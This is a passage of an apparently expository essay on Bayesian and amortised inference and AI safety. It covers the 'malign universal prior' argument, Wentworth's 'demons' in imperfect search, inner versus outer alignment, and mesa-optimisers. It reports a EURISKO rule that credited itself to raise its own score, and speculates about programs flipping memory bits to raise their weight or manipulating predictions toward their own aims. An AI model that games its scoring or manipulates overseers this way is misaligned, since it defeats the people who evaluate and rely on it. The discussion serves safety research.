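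Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) compares the programs' lengths more explicitly. If our universe (Predictoria) and the manipulators' universe (Adversaria) have the same laws of physics, both programs must contain those laws. The honest program must also contain Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the observer, while the malign program must also contain Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to one of its simulations. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argued that the lengths could be nearly equal, because Adversaria's simulation technology would develop from its starting conditions and need no separate description.

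Wyeth concludes that the result depends on whether it takes more bits to specify Adversaria or to locate an observer in a universe mostly of stars and dust. Adversaria saves some bits because its inhabitants would simulate only decision-makers. Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument, but took it more seriously after noticing that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under it, the observer's point of view is therefore a surprising fact that needs explaining, and one explanation is that someone is simulating it.

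Wyeth still lists many conditions Adversaria would have to meet. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there early enough that specifying the date doesn't take too many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. The hypothesis also loses probability whenever an intervention it predicts fails to occur. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

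*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) points out that beings inside a program cannot compute the universal prior either, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using a practical substitute, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before making its first useful prediction is extremely slow. A commenter replied that manipulation may need only a rough understanding, just as an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess what will win its trust without simulating it. The commenter conceded that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power would be safe, because nothing inside it could predict better with less of it.

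The speed prior penalizes programs for running time as well as length, adding one bit each time the running time doubles. A simulation of 10^60 steps would add only about 200 bits, or 25 bytes, compared with Xu's upper figure of 1,000 bytes. Demski also finds heavier penalties unconvincing, because a program could spread the computation it needs for a malign turn over the whole period in which the system has to keep running.

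*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) claims that the argument does not really need Solomonoff induction. A review posted below Xu's essay takes a similar view and lists three ingredients: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the observer's own data, and enough reasoning power to infer what kinds of beings might be running simulations. On that account, a predictor could be vulnerable without running any universe, because it could reason about who might be running one. If so, the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction is not a complete defence, although a particle filter that tracks a vehicle has none of the necessary reasoning power.

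The argument is therefore a long chain of estimates, and even its proponents call the numbers guesses. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

### What each method does with a malign hypothesis

Let T be the true program and M a malign one. Dividing Bayes' rule for M by Bayes' rule for T removes p(d) and leaves

p(M | d) / p(T | d) = [p(d | M) / p(d | T)] · [p(M) / p(T)]

As long as M gives every observation the same probability as T does, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the data don't change the odds. A commenter on Wyeth's essay made the same point about simulations that nobody can tell from reality. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and there are no other hypotheses, M still has probability 1/1,001 after a million observations.

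A faithful sampler draws M about once in a thousand draws, and 1,000 independent draws include it at least once with probability 63%. Drawing M is nearly always harmless, because M makes the same predictions as T until the critical moment. If a system acts on a single draw at that moment, it follows M with probability 1/1,001. If it averages over the whole posterior, M changes any predicted probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

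A method that returns only the most probable hypothesis will never return M at these odds. But if M is more probable than T, the method will return M every time, and the probability left on T gives no protection. Variational fits can behave the same way because they tend to keep one mode. Dropping M when it has probability 1/1,001 adds only 0.001 nats to the divergence. If M has 60% of the posterior, the divergence is 0.51 nats when the fit keeps only M and 0.92 when it keeps only T, so the best one-mode fit is entirely malign. A crude approximation may therefore be safer or more dangerous than exact inference, depending on which hypothesis is more probable.

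A particle filter with 100 programs as its particles would start with a copy of M in about one run in ten. Because M and T score equally well, resampling would then change M's share at random, and M would eventually make up the whole population in about one run in a thousand.

Each bit by which M outpredicts T doubles M's odds, so ten bits are enough to cancel a 1,000-to-1 disadvantage. M can outpredict a poor hypothesis but cannot outpredict a true one for long, so it is important that the hypothesis class contains the truth (realisability) and that the sampler has found it. M's wrong prediction also lowers its odds. If M gave probability 0.001 to an event that T considered certain, and the event happens, M's odds fall by a factor of a thousand, but by then someone has already acted on the prediction. One proposed defence is to act only when several leading hypotheses agree.

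### Hypotheses too simple to plan

Much of the hand-designed inference that people run in practice avoids this problem, because its hypotheses are too simple to contain a planner. The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking moving objects, and each of its hypotheses is a short list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity. Suppose that the track sensor reported direction as well as distance. The filter would hold a mean m and a variance V for the object's position, and a reading y with an error variance of 1 would change them to

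m′ = m + K·(y − m) and V′ = (1 − K)·V, where K = V/(V + 1)

If m is −5, V is 4 and the reading is −4, then K is 0.8, the new mean is −4.2 and the new variance is 0.8. These are the mean and variance of the exact posterior if the prior and the noise are bell curves and the object's motion follows a linear rule. The filter carries forward only those two numbers, which can't encode a plan to mislead anyone.

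A hidden Markov model assumes that the world is always in one of a fixed set of states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and produces readings with probabilities that depend on the current state. With ten states and four possible readings, the model consists of a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities and a ten-by-four table of reading probabilities, or 140 numbers in total. Each explanation is a sequence of states. A computer can update the exact probabilities of the current state with a little over 100 multiplications per reading, so there is no imperfect search to exploit either.

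The protection depends on the model being small. A model with ten states can store at most 3.3 bits of information about the past. A computer with n bits of memory is a machine with 2^n states, so a sufficiently large hidden Markov model could contain any program that fits in that memory. Representing one kilobyte of memory would take more than 10^2,400 states. Nobody could write out a transition table of that size, but a compact rule can define one, as a program does. No theorem establishes how many states a planner needs. Ten is clearly too few, but a model whose states and transitions come from a general-purpose simulator may have enough.

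Restricting the hypotheses makes it more likely that none of them is true. A Kalman filter cannot represent the 70:30 posterior of the original track problem, because it has only one bell curve. A hidden Markov model with ten states cannot count twenty open brackets and predict twenty closing ones. When none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior typically concentrates on the one whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. That hypothesis can get a probability near 1 even if all its important predictions are bad. The designer has replaced the risk of a malign hypothesis with the risk of ordinary error, which is usually better for a tracking system.

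A small model isn't enough for some tasks. Demski observes that a good predictor of text has to model much of the world, including people who have goals and make plans, and asks which tasks are simple enough to leave all that out. Tracking a vehicle with known dynamics is a good candidate, but continuing a conversation is not. Even when a small model is enough, people it leaves out may be able to exploit it. For example, a driver who knows the assumptions behind a Kalman filter might find a way to fool it, though in that case the unintended objective belongs to the driver.

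### A search that strengthens its own traps

John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes how an objective might arise from the search, without help from the prior. Wentworth pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hilly, high-dimensional surface, jolted at random as it goes. To one side of the ball is a steep drop, behind a small bump that the jolts would normally carry it over. As the ball rolls on, the bump happens to get taller, until the ball has no realistic chance of crossing it. In other places, two bumps push the ball in different directions, and it follows one and leaves the other behind. Over a long descent, the ball tends to end up beside whichever bumps are best at keeping it there. It may finish in a narrow, winding, nearly flat channel with high walls, even though much lower ground is nearby.

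In Wentworth's general pattern, an optimisation process searches imperfectly because it uses only information about the nearby landscape, and something exploits this imperfection. A feedback loop then makes the exploitation increasingly effective, until a second optimisation process is working against the original one. Wentworth calls the result a demon. An MCMC chain stuck on the left side of the track is not a demon, because no process has compared different traps and kept the more effective ones.

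One of Wentworth's real examples is the origin of life. Chemical systems tend toward states of lower free energy, but energy barriers keep them out of many such states. Some early molecules happened to raise or lower barriers in a way that produced more copies of themselves, and biological evolution followed. Another example is a gene that biases inheritance so that more offspring carry it, even if this harms the species. The third is a company whose managers choose actions that make them look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers.

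A commenter gave the example of EURISKO, a program written by Douglas Lenat that searched for useful problem-solving rules and recorded which rules had created which others. One rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, which made the program use it more often. EURISKO was hand-designed and contained no neural network. The problem arose because the rules could edit the records that determined their own scores.

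Tessellating Hills, a toy model from February 2020, reproduces part of Wentworth's story with an explicit function. The search tries to minimise

L(x) = −x₀ + ε · Σ xⱼ·sⱼ(x), for j from 1 to 16

The first term slopes steadily downhill as x₀ increases. Each sⱼ is a fixed pattern of hills, made from five random waves, that repeats every 2π in each direction. The constant ε is 0.0025. All coordinates start at zero, so at first the hills have no height and the search moves along x₀.

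Because sⱼ is multiplied by xⱼ, pattern 7 gets taller as the search moves along x₇. If its ridges also happen to deflect the search further along x₇, the pattern strengthens itself, and the pattern with the strongest such effect outgrows the rest. After the search has moved 20π along x₇, the slopes that pattern 7 adds in the x₀ direction are typically about half as steep as the main slope, so they can compete with it.

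The experiment used gradient descent with constant-size steps and some random noise. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. A self-reinforcing combination of patterns then developed, and by about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

This result is easy to overstate. The model's creator agreed that it was contrived, since multiplying by xⱼ builds the strengthening effect into the function. One reader reproduced the stall with a single pattern of hills and no rivals. Another suggested that the search had got stuck on the first slanted ridge it met. If so, the model shows that a search can get trapped, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show the selection among traps that distinguishes a demon from a local minimum.

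Wentworth expects demons in any imperfect optimiser, including simulated annealing, which is an MCMC random walk whose target gradually sharpens. But statistical inference has some protections that a chemical system lacks. Another commenter pointed out that an algorithm analysing a fixed data set can restart from a random point, return to a saved state or run several copies at once. A trap can waste the algorithm's time but cannot grow stronger by taking its resources.

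MCMC also has a convergence theorem, under which high walls between valleys slow a chain but don't change the long-run share of time it spends in each valley. Gradient descent has no similar guarantee. Samplers that adjust their own proposals as they run need extra care because the chain's past then affects its future moves, so statisticians usually require the adjustments to fade away.

### Reweighting and natural selection

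The comparison with evolution is exact in one respect. When a new reading arrives, Bayes' rule changes the weight wᵢ of hypothesis i to

wᵢ′ = wᵢ·Lᵢ / Σ wⱼ·Lⱼ

where Lᵢ is the probability that hypothesis i gave to the reading. This has the same form as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in its version for separate generations. There wᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and Lᵢ is that type's fitness, meaning its average number of offspring. The denominator is the average fitness, L̄. Subtracting the old weight gives

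wᵢ′ − wᵢ = wᵢ·(Lᵢ − L̄) / L̄

so a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it predicts better than average. If three hypotheses with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a reading the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.24 and the new weights are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08.

Particle filters resemble evolution even more closely, because resampling acts like reproduction and the proposal step like mutation. If all the particles on one side of the track disappear by chance, geneticists would call that drift.

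Resampling differs from natural selection in what determines fitness. An animal can improve its prospects by storing food or driving away a rival, but a particle at −4.2 is only a number, and a fixed formula computes its likelihood from that number and the reading. It can score well only by being near a position that makes the reading probable. Resampling therefore selects only for prediction, as long as no particle can affect its own score.

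That condition could fail if the particles were programs. A program might find a way to change its own weight by altering the computer's memory, as the EURISKO rule changed its own credit. Demski's prospectus mentions row-hammer attacks, in which software repeatedly accesses one part of memory to flip bits in a neighbouring part that it has no permission to write to. The natural defence is ordinary computer security, which a sampler over positions doesn't need.

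The condition could also fail if the predictions influence the data. Suppose that a filter forecasts whether a vehicle will turn left or right at each junction, and that the driver follows the displayed forecast 90% of the time. Hypothesis A gives "left" a probability of 90%, and hypothesis B gives it 10%. If A has slightly more weight, the display shows "left" and the driver probably turns left, in which case the odds in favour of A rise ninefold. If B had started with slightly more weight, it would probably have gained in the same way. The reweighting formula is unchanged, but it now favours predictions that make themselves true. A and B are only tables of probabilities, but a program with a model of the driver could in principle use the same feedback to pursue an aim of its own.

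None of the examples in this debate is a demon in a real statistical sampler. Wentworth's cases come from chemistry, genetics and business, EURISKO searched for rules, and Tessellating Hills is gradient descent on an invented function. This is only weak evidence that samplers are immune, because Wentworth was collecting illustrations from different fields, not surveying inference software. Better evidence is that a sampler over positions, with a fixed data set and likelihood formula, gives its candidates no way to influence their scores.

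### Whether a bad prior is a badly specified aim

Outer alignment means specifying the right objective, and inner alignment means getting a system to pursue the specified objective. Under Wentworth's division between the prior and the search, agents in a prior are an outer alignment problem, and manipulation of the search is the only inner alignment problem.

Wentworth illustrated this view in 2020 with a character called Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate a predictive model that knows about him. If someone asks the model what Dr Nefarious will do, an accurate answer lets him influence whoever relies on it by choosing how to behave, while an inaccurate answer is useless. The only way to avoid the problem is not to ask, and sometimes people need to know. Wentworth concludes that the fault is in the request, even though the problem looks like a hostile agent inside the model. A better search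 would not help, because it isn't clear what a good answer would be.

Wentworth argues more generally that an objective has no definite meaning apart from the data and the prior. Suppose someone trains an image classifier and swaps "true" and "false" in the labels. Swapping them in the scoring rule instead would produce the same bad classifier, so it makes little sense to call one mistake a problem with the data and the other a problem with the objective. By the same reasoning, a prior that gives too much weight to malign programs is part of a badly specified objective.

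Demski accepted that the Dr Nefarious problem could be an outer one, but saw no reason why it couldn't also be an inner one. He and Wentworth disagreed more deeply about whether real systems ever face the fully specified problem that Wentworth's division assumes. People who train a classifier want it to be accurate on future data, which they can't measure, so they optimise a substitute. They often stop before reaching the best available score on that substitute, because the classifier then works better on new data. In such cases the prior and the search both fill in missing information, and it may be impossible to separate them.

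Demski also argued that agents in a prior differ from its other defects because the usual measures of average error would not reveal a single well-timed mistake. Wentworth came to find it plausible that people could handle uncertainty, including the problem of agents inside it, separately from specifying goals. The two did not settle on a common definition.

By Wentworth's classification, an exact sampler cannot have an inner alignment problem, while by Demski's it can. Both agree that it could give a malign answer. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If something is exploiting an imperfect search, longer chains, fresh starting points and more particles should weaken it, because the answer then depends less on the path the search took. If a malign hypothesis has a large share of the posterior, more computation only makes the sampler reproduce that share more accurately, so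 the remedy is a different prior, a narrower class of hypotheses or a more cautious way of acting on the posterior. None of these remedies would stop Dr Nefarious, because his influence comes from a correct prediction.

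## How amortised inference networks are trained and where they err

Training an amortised inference network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss averaged over simulated data. Only the exact posterior minimises this loss. But because the loss is an average, it barely constrains the network on data that the simulator rarely or never produces.

### The training loop

For the track sensor, each training step draws a position x from the prior, simulates a reading d from it and feeds d to the network, which outputs a distribution q(x | d). The training algorithm then computes the log loss, −log q(x | d), at the position that produced the reading, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The drawn position serves as the correct answer, so training doesn't require calculating a posterior or even a likelihood.

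Suppose that the network outputs only s, the probability that the object is on the left. Among simulated positions that give a reading near 4, 70% are on the left, so the average loss there is

−0.7·log s − 0.3·log(1 − s)

The expected loss is lowest at s = 0.7, where it is 0.611 nats. At s = 0.9 it is 0.765 nats, because the large increase in loss when the object is on the right outweighs the small decrease when it is on the left.

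The same reasoning works for any prior and simulator. Drawing x and then d produces the same pairs, equally often, as drawing d and then drawing x from the posterior p(x | d). Adding and subtracting log p(x | d) therefore splits the average loss of any network q into two parts:

E[−log q(x | d)] = E_d[ KL(p(x | d) ‖ q(x | d)) ] + E_d[ H(p(x | d)) ]

Here E_d is an average over simulated data, and H is the entropy of the posterior, the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect answer. The entropy doesn't depend on the network, so training can only reduce the KL term. Because log y is at most y − 1,

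−KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p·log(q/p) ≤ ∫ p·(q/p − 1) ≤ 0

with equality only when q = p. The exact posterior is therefore the unique minimiser, except on data sets with a total probability of zero, where the network's answers have no effect on the loss.

The KL term is the amortisation error. With s = 0.9 at every reading, it would be 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154 nats.

The proof concerns the best of all possible functions. A real network can represent only some functions, trains on a finite number of simulations, and may not reach the best weights available.

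### Kinds of inference network

In neural posterior estimation (NPE), the network outputs a distribution over the unknown quantities in a scientific model. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* that NPE suits models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood is unknown or impractical to compute. Its applications include particle physics and cosmology.

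The log loss requires an output whose density a computer can evaluate. A mixture-density network satisfies this by outputting the weights, means and variances of several bell curves. For a reading d well away from zero on the track, perfect training would give two curves with weights 0.7 and 0.3, means −d and d, and variances of 1. A normalising flow is more flexible because it passes a simple bell curve through a series of invertible transformations, which the network adjusts to suit the data.

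The network must also be able to process the data. Shreshtth and colleagues describe an architecture called Deep Sets for observations whose order doesn't matter. It uses one small network to convert each observation into a list of numbers, adds the lists together, and uses another network to turn the total into an answer. For several readings from the same spot on the track, the total would only need to contain the sum and number of readings, because these determine the posterior.

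An NPE network usually works only for the study design it was trained on. Wu and colleagues point out that a network trained on an experiment with three conditions cannot process data from an experiment with four. They worked around this by training a network on two conditions, splitting larger experiments into pairs, and combining the resulting posteriors.

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) takes a whole data set as its input, along with a new case, and predicts something about that case. The data set might be a table of patients with known diagnoses, and the new case a patient without one. If d is the table, z the new patient's measurements and y the diagnosis, the target is the posterior predictive distribution:

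p(y | z, d) = ∫ p(y | z, x) · p(x | d) dx

Each x is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, weighting each process by its posterior probability.

At each training step, a computer draws a process from a prior that people designed, simulates a table from it, hides some of the labels and scores the network's predictions of them with the log loss. The proof above still applies, with the hidden label in place of x. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes two leading examples, TabPFN and TabICL, which train on millions of synthetic tables. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network takes each new table as input.

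PFNs can also estimate the unknown quantities themselves. In *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026) trained three PFNs to replace the MCMC in MixSIAR, a program ecologists use to infer animals' diets from chemical traces in their tissues. Each network trained for about two days on newly simulated data sets and outputs a 1,000-bin histogram for each quantity.

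Parnell and colleagues tested the networks on simulated data sets with known diets. Under MixSIAR's usual assumptions about measurement error, the networks were 3% to 4% less accurate than MCMC on average. The networks' 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 97% of the time. Each fit with a network took less than a second, while MixSIAR's long runs took 42 to 60 minutes.

A variational autoencoder uses a different loss to train an inference network, the encoder, together with another network that models how the data arise. The encoder maximises the ELBO averaged over the training data, so it minimises KL(q ‖ p), whereas the log loss minimises KL(p ‖ q). For a reading of 4 metres, a perfectly trained encoder that could output only one bell curve would keep just the left-hand side, like the variational fit. The log loss would favour the wide curve centred on −1.6.

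*Neural Diffusion Intensity Models for Point Process Data* (2026) compares an amortised variational posterior with long MCMC runs for a model of events in time. The two matched closely. The network was more accurate on its training data than on new data, but this gap vanished once the training set contained more than about 16 observations.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, build an explanation step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the chance of finishing with a given explanation is proportional to its score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the trained network samples from the posterior. The network often trains on explanations it has built itself, so it can miss a mode it never reaches.

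### How close a trained network comes to the posterior

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found little direct evidence on how closely PFNs match the posterior predictive distribution, so they measured it. They first compared a PFN in use with an oracle given the true process that generated each table, and divided the PFN's extra loss by source into three kinds.

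- **Context error** is the loss that even exact Bayesian inference would incur because a finite table doesn't identify the process behind it.
- **Amortisation error** is the network's average divergence from the exact answer, over tables drawn from the training prior.
- **Prior error** arises because real tables don't follow the training prior.

If λ is the share of real tasks that the prior could generate, the full formula is

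extra loss = coverage + λ·(amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ)·off-support

The prior error has three parts, coverage, transport and off-support. Coverage measures how far the real processes are from the closest ones the prior can generate. Transport is positive when real use favours the kinds of table that the network handles badly. Off-support is the network's extra loss on tasks outside the prior, compared with the closest process that the prior can generate. Transport can be negative if most tables in real use are easy for the network, and so can off-support if the network generalises well beyond its prior.

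Training targets only the amortisation error, which the formula averages over the training prior. A network with a small amortisation error can therefore still do badly if it is often given tables that were rare in training.

Measuring amortisation error requires something close to the exact answer. Nobody can compute that for the priors behind leading PFNs, because these priors generate data using hidden variables and abrupt thresholds, so the likelihood has no usable formula. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore trained new PFNs on a simpler prior. In their most realistic version, the generator used for TabICL produced the features of each table, and a small random neural network produced the labels.

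This prior has a likelihood that MCMC can use. Each task used 24 chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Pooling more than about 12 chains barely improved the predictions, which suggests that 24 were enough for prediction, although the result is still not the exact posterior.

The PFNs' average loss was very close to that of the MCMC reference on tables with 4 to 4,096 labelled rows. MCMC was slightly better at predicting classes. The PFN was better at predicting continuous quantities on some of the largest tables, but the reference's pooled chains had become too spread out on those tables.

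The remaining error was concentrated in a small share of inputs. In tables with 64 labelled rows, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the total divergence, and in tables with 1,024 rows or more they accounted for over 80%. These inputs were near the boundary between the two classes. They were spread over many tasks, since the worst 10% of tasks accounted for at most a third of the divergence.

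With 64 rows, the PFN's divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain, and with 4,096 rows it was 5.5 times. At the larger size, the PFN's probability fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. The PFN was still well calibrated on average. Outcomes it gave an 80% probability happened about 80% of the time. Good calibration across many cases therefore doesn't show that any single answer is close to the posterior.

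Hülskamp and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to inputs that are rare under the prior. Some of their evidence supports this directly. At 4,096 rows, a PFN trained on relatively few large tables had 11 times the divergence of a single MCMC chain, while a PFN trained on more large tables had 5.5 times. They also multiplied the features by 1.5, 2 or 3, which made them less typical of the training data. The same random networks still produced the labels, so the exact answer under the training prior remained the right target, and MCMC could still estimate it. The gap between the PFN and MCMC grew with the multiplier at every table size from 64 rows up.

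Larger networks trained on the full TabICL prior still make some errors, but the evidence about these is weaker. No reference posterior exists to check them against, so Hülskamp and colleagues say only that the affected inputs are plausibly rare.

Developers can generate large numbers of synthetic tables to train PFNs, but many scientific simulators are too slow to produce that many examples. With few simulations, a network may concentrate its probability too tightly around its training examples and become overconfident, meaning that its 95% regions contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In 2022, Joeri Hermans and colleagues found overconfident posteriors across several kinds of simulation-based inference and warned of a "trust crisis".

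Networks trained with standard neural posterior estimation (NPE) can still be overconfident. Laplante and colleagues tested standard NPE on four common problems, with up to 16,384 training simulations. The posteriors were overconfident on two of them, including a model of predator and prey populations, and more simulations reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Average coverage on the other two was close to correct. In a cosmology application with 900 training simulations, standard NPE was severely overconfident. These comparisons left out early stopping and other common protections against overfitting, so a carefully tuned network might do better.

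### Errors that networks share

When no reference posterior is available, people can train several networks independently and compare their answers. Let p be the exact answer, q₁ to q_K the networks' answers and q̄ their average. Hülskamp and colleagues use a standard identity:

average of KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + G

where G is the improvement in expected log loss from averaging the networks' answers. It is zero when all the networks agree and positive when they don't. The other term, KL(p ‖ q̄), is the error that remains after averaging, which the networks share.

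Suppose that one network gives a probability of 0.6 that the object is on the left, and another gives 0.8. Their errors average 0.025 nats, but their answers average to the correct probability, 0.7, so none of the error is shared. If both networks instead give 0.9, they agree perfectly, but each has an error of 0.154 nats, about six times the average in the first case.

This happens because comparing networks with one another doesn't involve the exact answer. If every network makes the same error, the differences between them don't change. Networks with the same architecture, training prior and optimiser may well share errors, since they have the same limits on what they can represent and the same gaps in their training data.

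Hülskamp and colleagues tested whether disagreement between networks disappears as the number of training tables grows. The error due to limited data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tables, as theory predicts. Disagreement fell quickly at first, then levelled off after about 10,000 tables. After that, the share of real test cases on which two small TabICL networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%.

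Increasing the network's size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the disagreement rate on synthetic tables from 9.4% to 8.2%. Since these tables came from the training prior, a mismatch with real data cannot explain the disagreement.

They then trained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million parameters each. Averaging the networks' predictions improved the log score by about 0.8% on 170 real classification data sets. The identity guarantees some gain whenever the networks disagree, so the size of the gain is more informative than the fact that there was one. The gain stayed about the same after each of three stages of training, even though the individual networks kept improving. These networks trained for only about a quarter as many steps as the official version, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would still disagree after a full training run.

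### Data that the prior does not generate

Training does not constrain a network's output on data that the prior cannot generate, because those data never enter the average loss. Two networks could agree on every data set that the prior can generate, disagree completely on one that it cannot, and still have the same loss. More simulations from the same prior would not distinguish them.

Data that are possible but extremely improbable have almost the same effect. Suppose the track sensor reads 250 metres. The prior places the object within 100 metres, and the noise has a standard error of one metre, so no realistic training run will include such a reading. The network will still produce an answer, which depends on how a function fitted to readings up to about 100 metres happens to extrapolate to 250. It might put the object at either end of the range or spread the probability over the whole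 track.

The exact posterior for that reading puts the object within a few centimetres of one end of the range, with the usual 70:30 split, because those positions explain the reading least badly. MCMC with a suitable proposal would find this answer. It would probably be wrong, since a faulty sensor or a longer track is a better explanation, but someone could understand where it came from. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) similarly states that when a model is wrong, MCMC converges to the closest fit the model allows, which is interpretable, while an amortised network has to extrapolate.

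MCMC has no such advantage if the model makes the data strictly impossible, because the posterior is undefined when p(d) = 0.

The simulation gap is the difference between real data and the data that the prior and simulator produce. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) explains that NPE deteriorates as this gap widens, because its loss is an average over simulated data. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that the resulting inferences can be "arbitrarily wrong".

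Kucharský and colleagues tested this on the problem of judging whether two groups of measurements had the same mean, which has an exact formula for the answer. All the networks estimated the strength of the evidence fairly precisely on data from the models used in training. When the researchers shifted the two groups in opposite directions, beyond what the models would normally produce, the networks that directly estimated either the evidence or each model's probability became inaccurate. The formula still gave the correct answer for the models as specified, so the errors came from the networks.

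With real data, the network's failures are often harder to separate from the model's. Parnell and colleagues simulated diet data that violated MixSIAR's assumptions. In one study design, the networks' loss of accuracy relative to MCMC grew from 4% to 13% when the measurement errors had heavy tails, and to 11% when the errors were skewed. In another design, the same changes made little difference. When they supplied biased values for how an animal's body alters the chemical traces, the 95% intervals from both the networks and MCMC contained the truth too rarely, which is a failure of the model.

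On real data, the networks' estimates of a food's share of the diet differed from MixSIAR's by up to 27 percentage points for geese and 22 for wolves. The largest differences were for foods that are barely distinguishable in the data. MixSIAR's model fits these data badly, and for the geese, changing its assumptions about measurement error changed its estimates as much as switching to the network did. Parnell and colleagues conclude that neither set of estimates is trustworthy until someone improves the model.

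A network can also err on datasets larger than those it was trained on, even if it handles their other features well. One of the diet networks was trained on studies of up to 1,000 animals. On larger studies, its posteriors were up to 30% wider than MCMC's, and the extra animals barely improved them. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) similarly tests an inference network on problems outside its training range. In one group of tests, the network's error was 0.027 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, compared with 0.0025 for an MCMC sampler. The network took 0.02 seconds per problem, while the sampler took 95 seconds.

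Tabular PFNs commonly fail when the new cases differ systematically from the labelled ones. The training procedure draws both from the same process, so the network is never trained on such a change. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of this change on 14 data sets. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points on seven, and by 83.5 points on the worst, but rose on two. An exact Bayesian calculation with the same prior would also assume that nothing had changed, so these figures combine the effects of that wrong assumption and the network's imperfect approximation.

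Newer PFNs handle such data better. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports the best overall result on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes data collected over time or in distinct groups. Conventional neural networks, tuned separately for each data set, still did better on those that were temporal, grouped or very large. Hülskamp and colleagues compared the probabilities predicted by their eight full-size networks on data from this benchmark that fell outside the training prior or its assumptions. The median disagreement was about four times as high as on ordinary data sets.

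Extrapolation sometimes helps. Hülskamp and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers trained networks on a limited set of linear regression problems. Once the set was diverse enough, the networks behaved as if their prior covered all such problems, not just those in the training set. This made them more useful on new problems, but it also meant that they did not reproduce the posterior implied by their training data.

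In 2023, Manuel Glöckler, Michael Deistler and Jakob Macke showed that deliberately chosen changes to the data could drastically alter the posterior that an inference network produced, even though the changes were tiny and almost impossible to notice. These errors served the aims of an attacker outside the network and occurred exactly where the attacker wanted them.

### One wrong reading

A network can have a low average loss and still make a serious error on a particular reading. Suppose a network gives the correct 70% probability of "left" for every reading except those between 57.00 and 57.01 metres, for which it gives 1%. The divergence on those readings is 2.6 nats, but the prior generates them only once in every 10,000 readings on average. The error therefore adds only 0.00026 nats to an average loss of 0.611. A test on 10,000 random simulated readings would miss that interval entirely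 37% of the time.

Training penalises such an error only in proportion to how often readings in this interval appear. A million training examples would include about 100 of them, which might be enough to correct the error. If only one reading in a billion fell in the interval, a million examples would probably include none, and the network's answer there would depend entirely on what it had learned from other readings.

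After training, running the network again on a reading of 57.005 metres gives the same 1%. An MCMC chain that proposes sign flips would move closer to 70% with every step, wherever it started. Networks that refine their answers in stages, like those of Marino, Yue and Mandt, can run for more stages, but there is no general guarantee that this brings them closer to the posterior.

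## How an inference network could come to contain an objective

A network that gives the wrong side for readings near 57.005 metres has made an ordinary error, because nothing selected those readings. For an unintended objective to select them, training would have to produce a network that runs its own search and scores options by something other than how well they fit the data. There is good evidence that networks can learn to search, but much less evidence that a network trained for inference would search for anything except a good fit.

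### When training favours an internal search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so ten bits pick out about one option in a thousand. Training can spend its effort on tuning the network's responses in advance, or on building a search that the network runs on each new problem. Suppose that training supplies P bits in total, that problems come in N kinds with completely different solutions, and that a search worth x bits costs f(x) bits to build. The optimisation applied to each problem is then

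(P − f(x))/N + x

The network can direct all of its search at the current problem, but the tuning has to cover all N kinds of problem, so each kind gets only 1/N of it.

If each bit of search takes 1,000 bits to build, the total becomes P/N + x·(1 − 1,000/N). With ten kinds of problem, one bit of search uses 100 bits of tuning per problem, so it isn't worth building. With a million kinds, it uses only a thousandth of a bit. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it shows why varied tasks favour search.

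A network for the track sensor gains nothing from searching, since one short formula gives the answer for every reading. A prior-data fitted network, however, has to infer the relationship between measurements and diagnoses after it receives each synthetic table, because that relationship changes from one table to the next.

Pressure toward short descriptions has a similar effect. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, so training that favours short programs might produce a general maze-solver from a single example. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in larger networks, because they can represent more algorithms, and in networks that store intermediate results, because a search then has more time to finish. Predicting people may favour search too, since a network that models how people plan could use the same machinery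 to plan.

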